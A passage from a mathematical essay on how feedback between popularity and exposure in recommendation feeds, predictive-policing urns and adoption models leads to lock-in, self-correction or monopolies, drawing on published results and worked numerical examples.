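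The same holds for takeovers by chance. Doerr and Zheng proved that the expected number of rounds before only one value of an irrelevant bit ever appears again is proportional to N/η². For N = 10 and η = 0.1, the estimate from an even start is about 1,390 rounds, or 13,900 likes, which is as many likes as replacement takes with N = 100. When η is below one, the losing option's share never reaches zero. From some point on, the system never samples that option again, and its share is multiplied by 1 − η each round.

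This running average is also more reliable than Moran's random-overwrite record for the same amount of memory, because all likes fade at the same rate. A feed that updates after every like with η = 1/50 is as reliable as a random-overwrite record of 100 likes.

Lamberton and colleagues studied the choice of η using a model in which investors divide a fund between two traders. Each day the investors check one trader, chosen with probability equal to that trader's share of the fund. If that trader has had an outstanding day, the investors move a fraction of the other trader's money to the one they checked. This is the feed with an update after every like, and η is the fraction moved. Lamberton and colleagues proved that if the fraction is constant, the worse trader can end up with the whole fund, and that the chance of this tends to zero as the fraction does. In the running example, with an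 even start and η = 0.001, A wins at least 97% of the time by their bound. The takeover formula gives a probability far closer to 100%.

Lamberton and colleagues show that using large updates at first and smaller ones later avoids the trade-off only if the updates shrink fast enough. If the fraction moved on day n is C/(n + C), the better trader always wins as long as C is at most 1/b, or about 2.1 in the example. With a larger C, or with fractions that shrink like one over the square root of n, the worse trader sometimes takes everything. With C = 1 the better trader always wins, whatever the success rates, but the procedure is as impractically slow as the urn.

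### When certain lock-in takes too long to see

Even slight forgetting changes the eventual outcome, so it can be hard to tell from a simulation which regime a system is in. Pemantle and Skyrms report in *Network formation by reinforcement learning* that if Pólya's urn discounts the past at any constant rate, then from some point on every draw is the same colour. They then study a social version in which six people each pick two others to spend time with at each step. Each meeting makes the same people more likely to pick each other again, and everyone forgets a fixed fraction of past meetings at every step.

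Pemantle and Skyrms proved that for any rate of forgetting, such a group eventually splits into two closed cliques of three. When people forgot half the past at each step, all 1,000 simulated groups split. At 40% forgetting, 994 split within a million steps, but only 13 did at 30%, and none did at 20%. The simulations at 20% were too short to show the eventual split, so on their own they could be mistaken for evidence that the groups stay together.

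Pemantle and Skyrms explain why in *Time to absorption in discounted reinforcement models*. The time until the split grows exponentially with the reciprocal of the forgetting rate. Without forgetting, a group like this tends towards a state in which everyone mixes. This tendency persists when forgetting is slow, so only a very unlikely run of meetings can split the group into cliques. The two-option feed has no such pull towards the middle, so its waiting time grows only with 1/η² for a given N. Halving η makes a chance takeover in the feed take four times as long. In the group of six, a split was nearly certain at a forgetting rate of 40% but never appeared in a million steps at 20%.

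### Random delays: which kind of memory lets one topic take over

In the running average, memory fades by a constant factor per round. *Subtractive random forests* (Broutin, Devroye and colleagues, 2022) allows any pattern of fading. At each step, its model recommender ignores the user's preferences, draws a random delay, and repeats the topic it recommended that long ago. The model starts with an unlimited history of topics, each of which appeared once.

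If the probability of a delay falls by a constant factor with each extra step, the model is the running average with N = 1. An average delay of ten steps corresponds to η = 0.1. For Pólya's urn, the system would instead have to pick every moment in its history with equal probability, so the average delay would grow as the history lengthened.

Broutin and colleagues proved that if the average delay is finite, the system eventually recommends one topic forever. If the average delay is infinite and delays of every length are possible, every topic eventually disappears for good and others from the old pool replace it.

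The proof follows blocks of consecutive recommendations in which each one, after the first, copies an earlier one from the same block. A block ends only when a delay reaches back past its beginning, which becomes less likely as the block grows. If the average delay is finite, these probabilities have a finite sum, so some block never ends, and all its recommendations are of one topic. If the average delay is infinite, delays longer than the system's history keep occurring, and each one brings back a topic from the original pool.

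The average delay can be infinite even when long delays are rare. Suppose the chance that a delay is at least k steps is 1/k. The system then repeats its last recommendation half the time, and only one delay in a thousand reaches back 1,000 steps or more. Those rare delays are enough to prevent any topic from taking over permanently. If the chance is 1/k² instead, the average delay is finite and one topic takes over permanently.

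Which topic takes over depends largely on when it was recommended. The topic recommended just before the start has a chance of one divided by the average delay, or 2% if the delay averages 50 steps. Older topics have smaller chances. The wait for a takeover can also be very long. Broutin and colleagues' measure of the waiting time has a finite average only if the average squared delay is finite. If the chance of a delay of at least k steps is k^(−1.5), takeover is certain but that average is infinite.

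In *Subtractive Random Forests with Two Choices* (Calvillo, Devroye and Lugosi, 2026), the system draws two independent delays and offers the two corresponding topics, and the user always picks the one they like better. If the average delay is finite, the system only ever reaches back to a limited number of the original topics. If the user's preference order is also random, recommendations settle on the best of those few. Even with error-free choices, that topic may be mediocre, because the system never offers the better ones.

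With longer memory, the user's choice between two suggestions starts to improve the recommendations. If the average delay is infinite but the average of the shorter of the two delays is finite, the system considers more and more topics and its recommendations approach the best available. If even the shorter delay has an infinite average, both suggestions occasionally come from the distant past, and the user has to accept a poor topic. When the chance of a delay reaching k steps falls like k^(−α), recommendations approach the best available for α above 0.5 and up to 1. Simulations with α at 1.2, 0.6 and 0.3 showed the three behaviours. Calvillo and colleagues stress that their model leaves out content, user features and context, which limits how directly it applies to real platforms.

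### Predictive policing

In the policing urn model of Ensign and colleagues, past crime records determine where an officer goes next. If two areas have equal crime rates, the long-run split of patrols follows a Beta distribution set by the initial records, so patrols need not even out although the areas are alike. If the rates are 10% and 11%, Ensign and colleagues show that the area with the higher rate ends up with all the patrols with probability one.

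They describe this as runaway feedback, but with rates so close it would be extraordinarily slow. If the areas started even and there were no noise, the record would have to grow by a factor of 50 × 99¹⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, before the second area got 99% of patrols. In a city with an uneven arrest history, the more realistic problem is that the unevenness persists.

PredPol, the software that Ensign and colleagues had in mind, discards old records, so they also simulated an urn in which each record has a 1% chance of disappearing each day, using data from Oakland, California. The two areas with the most recorded incidents started with 609 and 379, and estimates of drug use implied 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day. Patrols allocated in proportion to those rates would spend 56.7% of their time in the first area. In 1,000 runs of 1,000 days, the simulated patrols shifted towards going only to that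 area.

Ensign and colleagues report similar results without the decay. However, a calculation that leaves out noise suggests that by day 1,000 the first area would receive about 94% of patrols with decay and about 70% without it. The direction is the same in both cases, but decay keeps the record at roughly 350 incidents, so each new incident continues to matter.

Residents also report crimes, whether or not an officer is nearby. If their reports and officers' discoveries count equally, the first area's long-run share is 59.9% instead of 100%, according to Ensign and colleagues' formula. That is still above 56.7%, because officers still discover more crime in the area they patrol more.

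They propose removing the remaining bias by discarding some discoveries. After an officer discovers a crime, the system draws a second ball from the urn and adds the record only if the two balls differ in colour. An area that gets 90% of patrols then loses 90% of its discoveries, and an area that gets 10% loses 10%. The chance of adding a record becomes x(1 − x)λ_A for area A and x(1 − x)λ_B for area B. The factor x(1 − x) is the same for both, so the urn converges to the ratio of the crime rates. In the feed, the same filter would hold A at 52% of exposure.

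Ensign and colleagues tested the filter on an implementation of PredPol that trained on the previous 180 days of incidents. In 300 simulated years without the filter, patrol shares varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right level. With it, they fluctuated around the correct ratio but were still quite noisy. The filter needs an adjustment for reported incidents, because these do not depend on patrols. These results all assume that discoveries and reports occur in proportion to actual crime. Ensign and colleagues cite considerable evidence that reporting varies by area and type of crime, in which case the corrected system could still settle on the wrong split.

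## The view that the loop corrects itself

The view that the loop corrects itself rests on inputs that do not depend on past popularity. In the policing model, for example, residents' reports keep an area in the crime records even if no officer ever patrols it. As long as such inputs continue, the trailing option keeps getting new chances and no lead is permanent.

According to *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (van de Rijt, 2019), a population can lock in on an inferior option only if the next person's probability of choosing it is at least as high as its share of past choices. Suppose 15% of people would choose it without knowing what others chose, but 95% of the first group chose it by chance. If people in the next group give equal weight to their own judgement and to popularity, 55% of them choose it. If the two groups are the same size, its overall popularity is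 then 75%, so 45% of a third group choose it. If this continues, its share falls towards 15%. Van de Rijt also reports experiments in which early errors shrank in this way.

By this test, even the feed without exploration corrects a lead for B on average. When B has 90% of exposure, its expected share of the next likes is only 89.3%. Under a replacement update, though, a single round without a like for A ends the correction permanently. Van de Rijt restricts the argument to settings where people can still find the unpopular option, but a feed may stop showing it. The feed corrects itself reliably only if the service keeps showing both kinds of post.

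### Adding exploration to the feed

Suppose the service divides a fraction ε of all showings evenly between A and B and allocates the rest by the latest round of likes. If K of the N likes went to A, the new exposure share is

$$x_{\text{new}} = (1-\varepsilon)\frac{K}{N} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2}.$$

For small s and ε, the expected change per round is about s·x(1 − x) − ε(x − 1/2). The preference pushes A's share up and exploration pulls it towards a half. The two effects balance when s·x(1 − x) = ε(x − 1/2), and the only solution between zero and one is

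$$x^* = \frac{s-\varepsilon+\sqrt{s^2+\varepsilon^2}}{2s}.$$

With approval probabilities of 0.52 for A and 0.48 for B, A's share settles near 89% when ε = 0.02 and near 67.5% when ε = 0.10. Without the approximation, the figures are 88.6% and 66.0%. The loop still amplifies a four-point gap in approval into a large gap in exposure, but B keeps a stable minority share.

The starting share does not appear in the formula, so an early lead for B does not affect where the feed settles. If B starts with 90% of exposure and ε = 0.02, A catches up with B in 21 rounds, compared with 28 without exploration. Once A's share is close to 89%, the remaining gap halves about every eight rounds.

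Other self-correcting models do not amplify the preference at all. *A Coupled Friedkin-Johnsen Model of Popularity Dynamics in Social Media* (Cocca, Frasca and Ravazzi, 2025) describes a model without random variation in which influencers compete for attention. If users do not influence each other, each user's attention to an influencer is a weighted average of the influencer's current popularity and a fixed quality score. Cocca and colleagues proved that popularity then becomes proportional to quality from any starting point, provided at least one user gives quality some weight. Two influencers with quality scores of 0.52 and 0.48 would end with 52% and 48% of popularity. This differs from the feed's 89% because quality in this model adds to attention regardless of exposure. In the feed, people can like only what they see, so exposure multiplies the effect of their preference.

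Exploration is much less effective under an accumulation update. For a = b, a result in Franchini's review implies that the distance from an even split shrinks in proportion to n^(−ε), where n is the number of likes on record. Halving that distance then takes about a thousand times as many likes if ε = 0.10 and about 10¹⁵ times as many if ε = 0.02. A real preference speeds this up, but convergence is still slow. In the running example with ε = 0.02, the feed approaches the same 89% as under replacement, but once it is close, halving the remaining gap takes several thousand times as many likes.

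### Noise and temporary monopolies

With sampling noise, A's share keeps moving instead of settling at one value, so the useful question is how much time it spends at each level.

Economists have studied this problem with a model of ants. Entomologists had found that when ants have two identical food sources, most of them crowd onto one and occasionally switch to the other. In Alan Kirman's model of this behaviour, an ant changes source either because an ant from the other source recruits it or, more rarely, on its own. *Schrödinger's ants* (Moran, Fosset and colleagues, 2020) solves a continuous version of the model. In the long run, the fraction x of ants at one source has a probability density proportional to [x(1 − x)]^(α−1), where α is the rate of spontaneous switching divided by the rate of recruitment.

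The feed with equal preferences follows the same equation. Exploration replaces spontaneous switching, and sampling noise has the same effect as recruitment. Matching the two sets of terms gives α = Nε, so A's long-run share has a Beta(Nε, Nε) distribution.

Nε is the expected number of likes per round that come from exploratory showings. If it is above one, the share is near a half most of the time. If it is below one, the distribution has peaks at both ends, and one option usually has nearly all the exposure. The table shows the effect for N = 100. The last column adds the preference and leaves out noise.

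| Exploration rate (ε) | Exploratory likes per round (Nε) | Rounds in which one option has over 90%, equal preferences | Rounds for a lead to halve on average, equal preferences | A's settled share, 0.52 against 0.48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0.2 | 67% | 346 | 98.8% |
| 0.01 | 1 | 20% | 69 | 94.1% |
| 0.02 | 2 | 6% | 34 | 89.0% |
| 0.10 | 10 | practically none | 7 | 67.5% |

Under partial forgetting, Nε/η replaces Nε, so a longer memory makes near-monopolies rarer. The independent input can also come from users. *Information cascade, Kirman's ant colony model, and kinetic Ising model* (2014) derives the same distribution for a mix of voters who decide independently and voters who follow the herd.

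In the first row of the table, the leader changes over time, but a single day's data would often look like lock-in because one option gets almost all the exposure. Moran and colleagues stress that no division of the ants is an equilibrium, because the colony keeps returning to every division. Without exploration, the first option to get all the exposure keeps it permanently.

Moran and colleagues also found that the time the colony takes to switch depends only on the rate of spontaneous switching. In the feed, this time is about 1/ε rounds, regardless of N. A larger round brings the trailing option more exploratory likes, about Nε/2, but if a = b, each has only a 1/N probability of leading to a takeover, so the trailing option takes over with probability ε/2 per round. An average monopoly, which may include a few exploratory showings of the other option, therefore lasts about 2/ε rounds.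 Monopolies form much faster than they end. With N = 100 and ε = 0.002, an average monopoly lasts about 1,000 rounds, while an even split gives way on a timescale of about 71 rounds, by Moran and colleagues' formula 1/(2ε + 1/N).

If people prefer A, the long-run density becomes

$$f(x) \propto e^{2Nsx}\,[x(1-x)]^{N\varepsilon-1}.$$

The geneticist Sewall Wright derived this formula for a population with selection and mutation. Tanaka and Wahl's *Surviving environmental change* (2022) compared it with full Wright–Fisher simulations and found it very accurate even for populations of 10. In the running example with N = 100 and ε = 0.02, the formula gives A an average share of 88% with a standard deviation of 8 points. B is ahead in about 0.15% of rounds.

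When exploration is rare, the preferred option's monopolies last longer than the other option's. *Optimal control and the dynamics of ancestral lineages* (LaMont, 2026) gives the rates at which a population with rare mutations switches between its two uniform states. In the feed's notation, A displaces B at a rate of εNs/(1 − e^(−2Ns)) per round, and B displaces A at a rate e^(2Ns) times lower. For ε = 0.002 and N = 10, B's monopolies last about 500 rounds and A's about 2,500. For N = 50, B's last about 125 rounds and A's about 370,000. At that N, a feed with 10,000 likes a day would correct a monopoly for B in about 15 hours, while a monopoly for A would last five years.

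Even rare exploration makes the outcome depend more on what people like. With N = 10 and no exploration, A wins from an even start with odds of 2.2 to 1, and the result is permanent. With rare exploration, the ratio of A's time in the lead to B's is about 5 to 1, the square of those odds.

### Channels that compete on quality

Ravazzi, Frasca and Cocca (2026), in *Ergodic and Metastable Behavior of Stochastic Popularity Dynamics in Social Networks*, add sampling noise to Cocca and colleagues' model and allow users to influence each other. In each step, the attention that user v gives to channel i is

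$$X_{v,i} = \alpha_v F_{v,i} + \beta_v \Pi_i + \gamma_v q_i.$$

Attention is the probability that the user engages with the channel in that step, for example by watching or liking a video. The first term represents social imitation and depends on F, the share of the user's contacts who engaged with the channel in the previous step, weighted by influence. The second represents the platform's promotion of popular channels and depends on Π, the channel's share of all engagements in the previous step. The third depends on the channel's fixed quality q. Each user's weights α, β and γ add up to one.

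Ravazzi and colleagues proved that if quality has no weight and the other two terms have some, the only permanent states are monopolies, in which every user engages with the same channel and no other. In a monopoly, attention to the leading channel is one and attention to the others is zero, so chance can no longer change anything. If influence can travel from any user to any other, the network reaches a monopoly with probability one. In the noise-free version, several channels can coexist indefinitely at levels that depend on the starting state. Sampling noise causes the entire difference, as it does in the feed.

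The eventual winner depends partly on where its early supporters are in the network. In an example with two communities, the first has much more influence on the second than the second has on the first. Ravazzi and colleagues' measure of initial support gives 84% of the weight to the level of support in the first community and 16% to that in the second, however many people each contains. The platform's popularity term counts every engagement equally, which can weaken or reverse the advantage of having early supporters in the first community.

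If every user gives quality some weight and every q lies strictly between zero and one, any pattern of engagement can follow any other. Ravazzi and colleagues proved that the model then has a single long-run distribution, so average popularity over a long enough period does not depend on how engagement starts. Their general bound on how long this takes is too loose to be useful. For 20 users, three channels and γ = 0.01, it exceeds 10¹²⁰ steps.

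The paper analyses small values of the quality weight γ separately and finds that the probability of leaving a monopoly is roughly proportional to γ. This is because a follower of the leading channel fails to engage with it with probability γ(1 − q), where q is that channel's quality, and engages with each rival with probability γ times the rival's quality. With 20 users, channels of quality 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, and γ = 0.001, a monopoly for the best channel has about a 2% chance of ending at each step, so it lasts about 50 steps on average.

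This end is only the first departure from unanimity, and most departures do not change which channel leads. In the same example, a rival gets an engagement in about 1% of steps. If about one in 20 of these engagements leads to a takeover, as the rule for chance takeovers suggests, the lead changes about once in 2,000 steps. The number of users cancels out of this estimate, as it did for the feed. By the same reasoning, each channel should lead for a share of the time roughly proportional to its quality, because quality in this model brings in new engagements but does not help a channel keep them. Two channels with qualities of 0.52 and 0.48 would lead about 52% and 48% of the time.

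Ravazzi and colleagues also proved that the fraction of time in a monopoly approaches one as γ approaches zero. The theorem applies to a fixed number of users, and its proof doesn't give a useful estimate of how small γ must be. Even for 20 users and three channels, the bound in the proof is uninformative unless γ is below 10⁻³⁰. With a million users, somebody would break an exact monopoly at almost every step unless γ were around one in a million or less.

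The simulations are more informative about realistic weights. One set consists of 60 runs of 5,000 steps, each with 500 users and five channels with qualities from 0.1 to 0.9. With γ = 0.8, better channels become more popular. With γ = 0.1 and equal weights on imitation and popularity, the channels' popularity distributions overlap, and a worse channel sometimes becomes very popular. With γ = 0.01 and a weight of 0.9 on popularity, each channel's popularity varies even more.

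A second set uses 20 users and the three channels described above. As γ falls from 0.1 to 0.001, popularity concentrates on one channel for longer periods, but it is less clear that quality determines which one. Ravazzi and colleagues report that at γ = 0.1 the channel with quality 0.4 dominated most often, followed by the channel with quality 0.1, even though the third channel had the highest quality, 0.5.

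Exploration by the platform can replace the quality term. Ravazzi and colleagues show that if the platform reserves some exposure for every channel, no monopoly is permanent, even when γ = 0. The probability of leaving a monopoly is then proportional to the sum of γ and the exploration rate. In one simulation with 500 users, five channels and γ = 0, the platform reduced each channel's deviation from an equal share of exposure by 15%, which is equivalent to distributing 15% of its exposure evenly. The channels stayed close to 20% each for 1,500 steps, whereas one took over without the intervention. This result fits the rule for the feed, since exploration accounted for dozens of engagements per step.

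### Viewing figures from French news channels

Ravazzi and colleagues compare the model with data they collected on 316,908 YouTube videos, the whole output of the 47 most prominent French news channels from 2006 to 2023. Their analysis covers June 2020 to July 2023 and the 21 channels that had published most extensively and without interruption. They measured a channel's popularity as its share of the group's weekly views.

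These shares moved irregularly from week to week, but for most channels, including France Inter, Brut and BFMTV, the average since the start of the period levelled off. The averages for Le Parisien and Le HuffPost kept rising or falling, which Ravazzi and colleagues suggest may be due to outside events or changes in quality. They conclude that the data are consistent with a random process with a stable long-run average.

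The data show that audience shares can fluctuate widely around fairly steady levels for three years, but they are weak evidence that a feedback loop corrected itself. Any running average responds less to new data as it lengthens, and after 150 weeks a new week's share moves the average by less than 1% of the difference between them. A Pólya urn would also pass the test, since its share settles at a level that early luck determines, and so would a set of channels with loyal audiences and no feedback.

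A self-correcting loop would return to the same shares from different starting points, but these data contain only one history. Ravazzi and colleagues report no monopolies in them, and so no case of one monopoly replacing another. The selection of the 21 channels also makes such a case harder to find, because it excludes any channel that lost its audience and stopped publishing. To identify the mechanism, researchers would need to know how often YouTube showed each channel, and ideally to vary that at random. Ravazzi and colleagues say their model is meant to explain rather than predict, and that they do not try to infer YouTube's recommendation rules.

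### Waiting for the correction

People who expect small leads to grow into dominance can accept this mathematics and still reply that a monopoly that ends only after a very long time is lock-in in practice. Game theorists had the same argument about social conventions in the 1990s. Binmore and Samuelson (1994), in *Muddling Through*, distinguish the long run, in which a population settles into an equilibrium that depends on where it started, from an "ultralong run", in which random shocks have moved it between equilibria many times. One can ignore history only in the ultralong run. Sandholm (1998), in *History Independent Prediction in Evolutionary Game Theory*, argues that a prediction that ignores history is credible only if the wait is on a human rather than an astronomical timescale.

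By that standard, the reply succeeds against exploration under an accumulation update, where halving a lead can take 10¹⁵ times as many likes. It also succeeds in some cases under replacement. If people like A and B equally, near-monopolies are the normal state only when ε is below 1/N, so a typical one lasts more than 2N rounds. At 10,000 likes a day, that is at least two days for N = 100 and at least 55 years for N = 10,000. Neither option is less liked on average in this case, but people who prefer the missing one still lose out.

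The reply is weaker when people prefer A but B has taken over, because the very long waits are for A's monopoly to end. In the example with N = 50 and ε = 0.002, B's monopoly ended after about 125 rounds, and larger rounds would shorten it further.

Sandholm reaches the opposite conclusion about conventions: the wait for a population to abandon one grows exponentially with its size, even if the existing convention is the worse one. In one of Sandholm's examples, two people who both choose Up get 2 each, two who both choose Down get 1 each, and a mismatched pair gets nothing, so Up is worth choosing only if more than a third of the others choose it. If everyone chooses Down and each person independently tries Up 5% of the time, the chance that more than a third try it at once is about one in nine million for 30 people and one in two trillion for 60. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction,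 and Coordination*, likewise found that history largely determines behaviour in large populations where anyone can meet anyone. The wait is much shorter if people interact only with a few neighbours, since a new convention can then start locally and spread. It is also shorter in Binmore and Samuelson's model, which assumes that people often make mistakes when they learn, so a single deviation can start a drift away from the old convention.

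The feed has no such threshold. If B has all the non-exploratory exposure and one exploratory showing earns A a like, A's expected share of likes is slightly higher in the next round than in this one. A can grow from there without a coordinated jump, as long as exposure rises in proportion to likes.

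## How steeply exposure responds to popularity

So far the feed has given each kind of post exposure in proportion to its likes. Many services favour the leader more strongly, for example by putting it at the top of a list. A service can also dampen a lead by giving the leader a smaller share of exposure than its share of likes. These choices can change which kind of post wins, even if people's preferences and the service's memory stay the same.

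Under proportional exposure, x could stand for both A's share of likes and its share of showings. Other rules separate the two, so let x now be A's share of the likes that the service counts, and h(x) the exposure share that A receives as a result. People who see A or B still like it with probability a or b, so the response function p(x) satisfies

$$\frac{p(x)}{1-p(x)} = \frac{a}{b}\cdot\frac{h(x)}{1-h(x)}.$$

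### Where the curve meets the diagonal

The urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth allows almost any response function p(x). With n likes on record, the next like changes A's share x by (p(x) − x)/(n + 1) on average. The share therefore tends to rise where the curve p(x) lies above the diagonal p = x and to fall where it lies below. If the curve crosses the diagonal from above to below, the share tends to return to the crossing after a small disturbance, but if it crosses from below to above, the share tends to move away. Franchini reports that for any continuous curve, the share converges with probability one to a point where the curve meets the diagonal.

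The curve for Pólya's urn is the diagonal, so any share can persist. With proportional exposure and approval rates of 52% and 48%, the curve lies above the diagonal everywhere between 0% and 100%, by at most about two percentage points, and A's share rises slowly towards 100%. With 2% exploration, the curve crosses the diagonal once, near 89%.

The slope of the curve at a crossing determines how fast the share approaches or leaves it. Without noise, a replacement update multiplies a small distance from the crossing by the slope in every round. Under accumulation, the distance changes in proportion to n raised to the power of the slope minus one. In both cases, the crossing attracts the share if the slope is below one and repels it if the slope is above one. The original feed has a slope of b/a = 12/13 at x = 1, so B's small remaining share shrinks by a thirteenth per round under replacement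 but only as n^(−1/13) under accumulation, the exponent May and Flournoy proved. The exposure rule and people's preferences determine where the crossings are, and the service's memory affects the speed and the noise.

The economist Brian Arthur began using such urns with Ermoliev and Kaniovski in the 1980s to model competing technologies. As Franchini explains, a technology can become more attractive as it spreads, so early adopters influence what later customers choose. *Ranking-based rich-get-richer processes* (Analytis, Gelastopoulos and Stojic, 2019) reports that Arthur and colleagues extended the theory to any number of options and showed that, under mild conditions, the process has a positive probability of ending at any stable crossing. If there are several stable crossings, early chance events can decide which technology wins.

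### Exposure as a power of popularity

Suppose the service weights each option by its number of likes raised to a power q. Let L be the logarithm of A's odds, ln(x/(1 − x)). Without noise, one round of replacement gives

$$L_{\text{new}} = qL + s.$$

With q = 1, each round adds the preference advantage s to A's lead L, as in the original feed. With q below one, each round also shrinks the existing lead, and the two effects balance at L = s/(1 − q). With q above one, each round also enlarges the existing lead, whichever option has it. The balance point, L = −s/(q − 1), is then a boundary: A takes over if L is above it, and B takes over if L is below it.

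| Exponent (q) | A's final share of likes | Share of likes above which B takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 54% | none |
| 0.9 | 69% | none |
| 1 | 100% | none |
| 1.1 | 100% or 0% | 69% |
| 2 | 100% or 0% | 52% |

The same crossings apply under accumulation, although the share takes much longer to reach them. An exponent below one keeps both options in circulation, and an exponent above one produces a monopoly. In practice the transition is gradual. At q = 0.98, A's final share is already 98%, and at q = 1.02, B takes over only if it starts with more than 98% of the likes.

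A steep rule also makes exploration much less effective. If the service assigns 10% of exposure regardless of past feedback, proportional exposure brings A to about 66% of showings from any starting point. With q = 2 and the same exploration, a feed that starts with B far ahead settles with about 94% of likes going to B. A gets barely more than its guaranteed 5% of showings, although people like it better. By the same calculation, exploration would have to exceed about 39% for A to recover from any starting point. Franchini reviews a similar model in which two investors earn wages as well as returns on their wealth. If returns rise with the square of wealth and the investors are equally able, an equal division is stable only if wages make up more than half of new income.

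### The majority of three

In an adoption model from this literature, each new customer asks three randomly chosen earlier customers and buys the product that most of them bought. The feed can do the same by drawing three likes at random from its record and showing the visitor whichever kind of post has at least two of them. A's exposure share is then

$$h(x) = x^3 + 3x^2(1-x) = 3x^2 - 2x^3.$$

If people like both options equally, a 52% share of past likes gives A 53.0% of the next ones. The slope at an even split is 1.5, so each round of replacement enlarges a small lead by about half. Without noise, A goes from 52% to 99.8% in ten rounds, even though people don't prefer it on average. With proportional exposure and a real preference of 52% to 48%, A needed 58 rounds to go from an even start to 99%.

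The majority rule also speeds up dominance under accumulation. Solving the equation for the average change shows that the number of likes on record grows in proportion to (2x − 1)²/(x(1 − x)). For x to go from 52% to 99%, the record has to grow about 15,000-fold. A feed that starts with 100 likes and collects 10,000 a day would get there in five months, whereas the proportional feed needed around 10²¹ years. Whether long memory preserves early leads without enlarging them therefore depends on the exposure rule as well.

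When people prefer A by 52% to 48%, the majority rule has a boundary at x = 46.0%. B takes over if its share of the likes rises clearly above 54%, which can easily happen by chance. With 100 likes per round and an even start, A begins 4.0 points above the boundary. Each round adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 points and multiplies the existing distance from the boundary by about 1.5, so early noise has the largest effect. The noise from all rounds combined is equivalent to a single disturbance at the start with a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. B therefore takes over in about 19% of runs, compared with 0.03% under proportional exposure.

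Dosi, Ermoliev and Kaniovski allowed customers to disagree with the majority. If each customer follows the majority of three with probability m and otherwise buys the other product, the response function for equally good products is

$$p(x) = 1-m+(2m-1)(3x^2-2x^3).$$

Its slope at an even split is 3(2m − 1)/2, which passes one at m = 5/6. Below that value, an even split is stable. Above it, the market settles at one of two unequal shares,

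$$x = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 \pm \sqrt{\frac{6m-5}{2m-1}}\right).$$

With m = 0.9 these are 85% and 15%, and with m = 0.85 they are 69% and 31%. This is lock-in without dominance, because the majority lasts but the other product keeps a steady minority of customers.

Just below the threshold, the market corrects itself, but very slowly. With m = 0.8, a lead under accumulation shrinks as n^(−0.1), so halving it takes about a thousand times as many customers. An observer could easily mistake this for lock-in.

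### Why larger samples make a majority rule steeper

The feed now has two sample sizes. N is still the number of likes in a round, and k is the number of past likes that the service samples before each showing. Increasing N reduces the noise without changing the curve. Increasing k makes the curve steeper if the service follows the majority of the sample.

With k = 101 and a 52% share for A, most of the sample favours A about 66% of the time. A larger sample identifies the leader more reliably, and the service then shows the leader however small its lead is. The table compares this with a proportional update, in which A's exposure equals its share of the sample. In the table, people like both options equally and A has 52% of all likes.

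| Likes sampled | A's expected exposure, proportional | Standard deviation of that exposure | Chance that the majority favours A | Slope of the majority rule at an even split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52% | 29 points | 53% | 1.5 |
| 11 | 52% | 15 points | 55% | 2.7 |
| 101 | 52% | 5 points | 66% | 8.0 |
| 1,001 | 52% | 1.6 points | 90% | 25 |

For large k, the slope is approximately the square root of 2k/π, so it grows without limit as k increases. A larger k also makes it easier for the worse option to keep a lead. When people prefer A to B by 52% to 48%, B needs 54% of past likes to take over if k = 3, but only about 50.3% if k = 101.

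Sooraj, Podder and Roy (2026), in *A Model of Opinion Dynamics Evolving via a Preferential Attachment Mechanism*, analyse a general model in which each newcomer samples k earlier people and responds to the sample's composition. If a newcomer who finds i supporters of A among k people chooses A with probability g(i/k), the average response is

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} g\!\left(\frac{i}{k}\right)\binom{k}{i}\,y^i(1-y)^{k-i},$$

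where y is the chance that a sampled person supports A. In their model, y can differ from A's share of the population because newcomers are more likely to consult people whom others have often consulted and agreed with.

The formula shows that the effect of sample size depends on the function g. Sampling smooths g, and a larger sample smooths it less. If g is the straight line g(i/k) = i/k, the average response is y for every k, so sample size affects only the noise. If g is a majority rule, it steps from zero to one, and a small sample smooths that step into a gentle curve while a large sample leaves it almost vertical.

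### A jump at one half

A ranked list can produce the same step without sampling, because one extra like can move an option from second place to first. Analytis and colleagues study processes in which the chance of each gain depends only on the current ranking. With two options, the response function is flat except for a jump at one half.

In one example, each option's share of new likes is proportional to its fixed appeal plus a bonus for its rank. A has an appeal of 0.52, B has 0.48, and the leader gets a bonus of 0.10. A therefore gets 0.62/1.10 = 56.4% of new likes when it leads, and B gets 0.58/1.10 = 52.7% when it leads. Because the leader gets more than half in both cases, either option can stay ahead permanently, but neither comes close to dominating.

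Analytis and colleagues proved that if leading helps an option in this way, the ranking eventually stops changing with probability one. Each time an option that gains faster while leading takes the lead, it has at least a fixed positive chance of keeping it permanently, so if it keeps regaining the lead, it will eventually keep it. They also proved that a ranking can be final only if, under that ranking, each option gains faster than the ones below it, leaving aside options that always gain identically. With a bonus of 0.03, B would get only 49.5% of new likes while leading, so A would eventually overtake it permanently.

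Suppose the options start level, both get the bonus whenever they are level, and likes arrive one at a time. From a tie, B takes the lead with probability 0.58/1.20, and the probability that it then never falls back to a tie is 1 − 0.52/0.58. The product is 0.05, and the same calculation for A gives 0.117, so B becomes the permanent leader in 0.05/(0.05 + 0.117), or 30%, of runs. For any bonus λ above 0.04, B's chance of becoming the permanent leader is (λ − 0.04)/(2λ), which approaches one half as the bonus grows.

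Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024), in *The marginal majority effect*, give a condition that also covers curves that rise gradually on either side of the jump. Let d be the better option's choice probability minus the worse option's when the two are equally popular. Let M be the jump in an option's choice probability when it becomes marginally more popular than its rival. If M is greater than d, the worse option has a positive probability of holding a majority forever.

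At equal popularity, the worse option's choice probability is d/2 below one half, and taking the lead raises it by M/2. If M exceeds d, the worse option's curve on the graph is therefore above the diagonal just to the right of one half. The model assumes that its choice probability always stays below one, so the curve must cross back below the diagonal further to the right, and that crossing is stable. With choice probabilities of 52% and 48% at equal popularity, any jump of more than four points is enough to produce this crossing. If the jump is ten points and the curve is otherwise flat, people choose B, the worse option, 53% of the time when it leads and 43% when it trails.

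The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because a steep enough smooth curve can also permit lock-in. Gelastopoulos and colleagues consider a logistic curve, in which the log-odds of choosing an option rise linearly with its popularity. With the same 52% to 48% preference, B can hold a lasting majority if the slope near the middle exceeds about 1.16, and its smallest stable majority is then about 68%. A jump can preserve a majority of only 53%, which a casual observer would hardly recognise as lock-in. In the experiments that Gelastopoulos and colleagues reanalyse, the worse option locked in when the jump was larger than its disadvantage, and rarely otherwise.

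### Long lists

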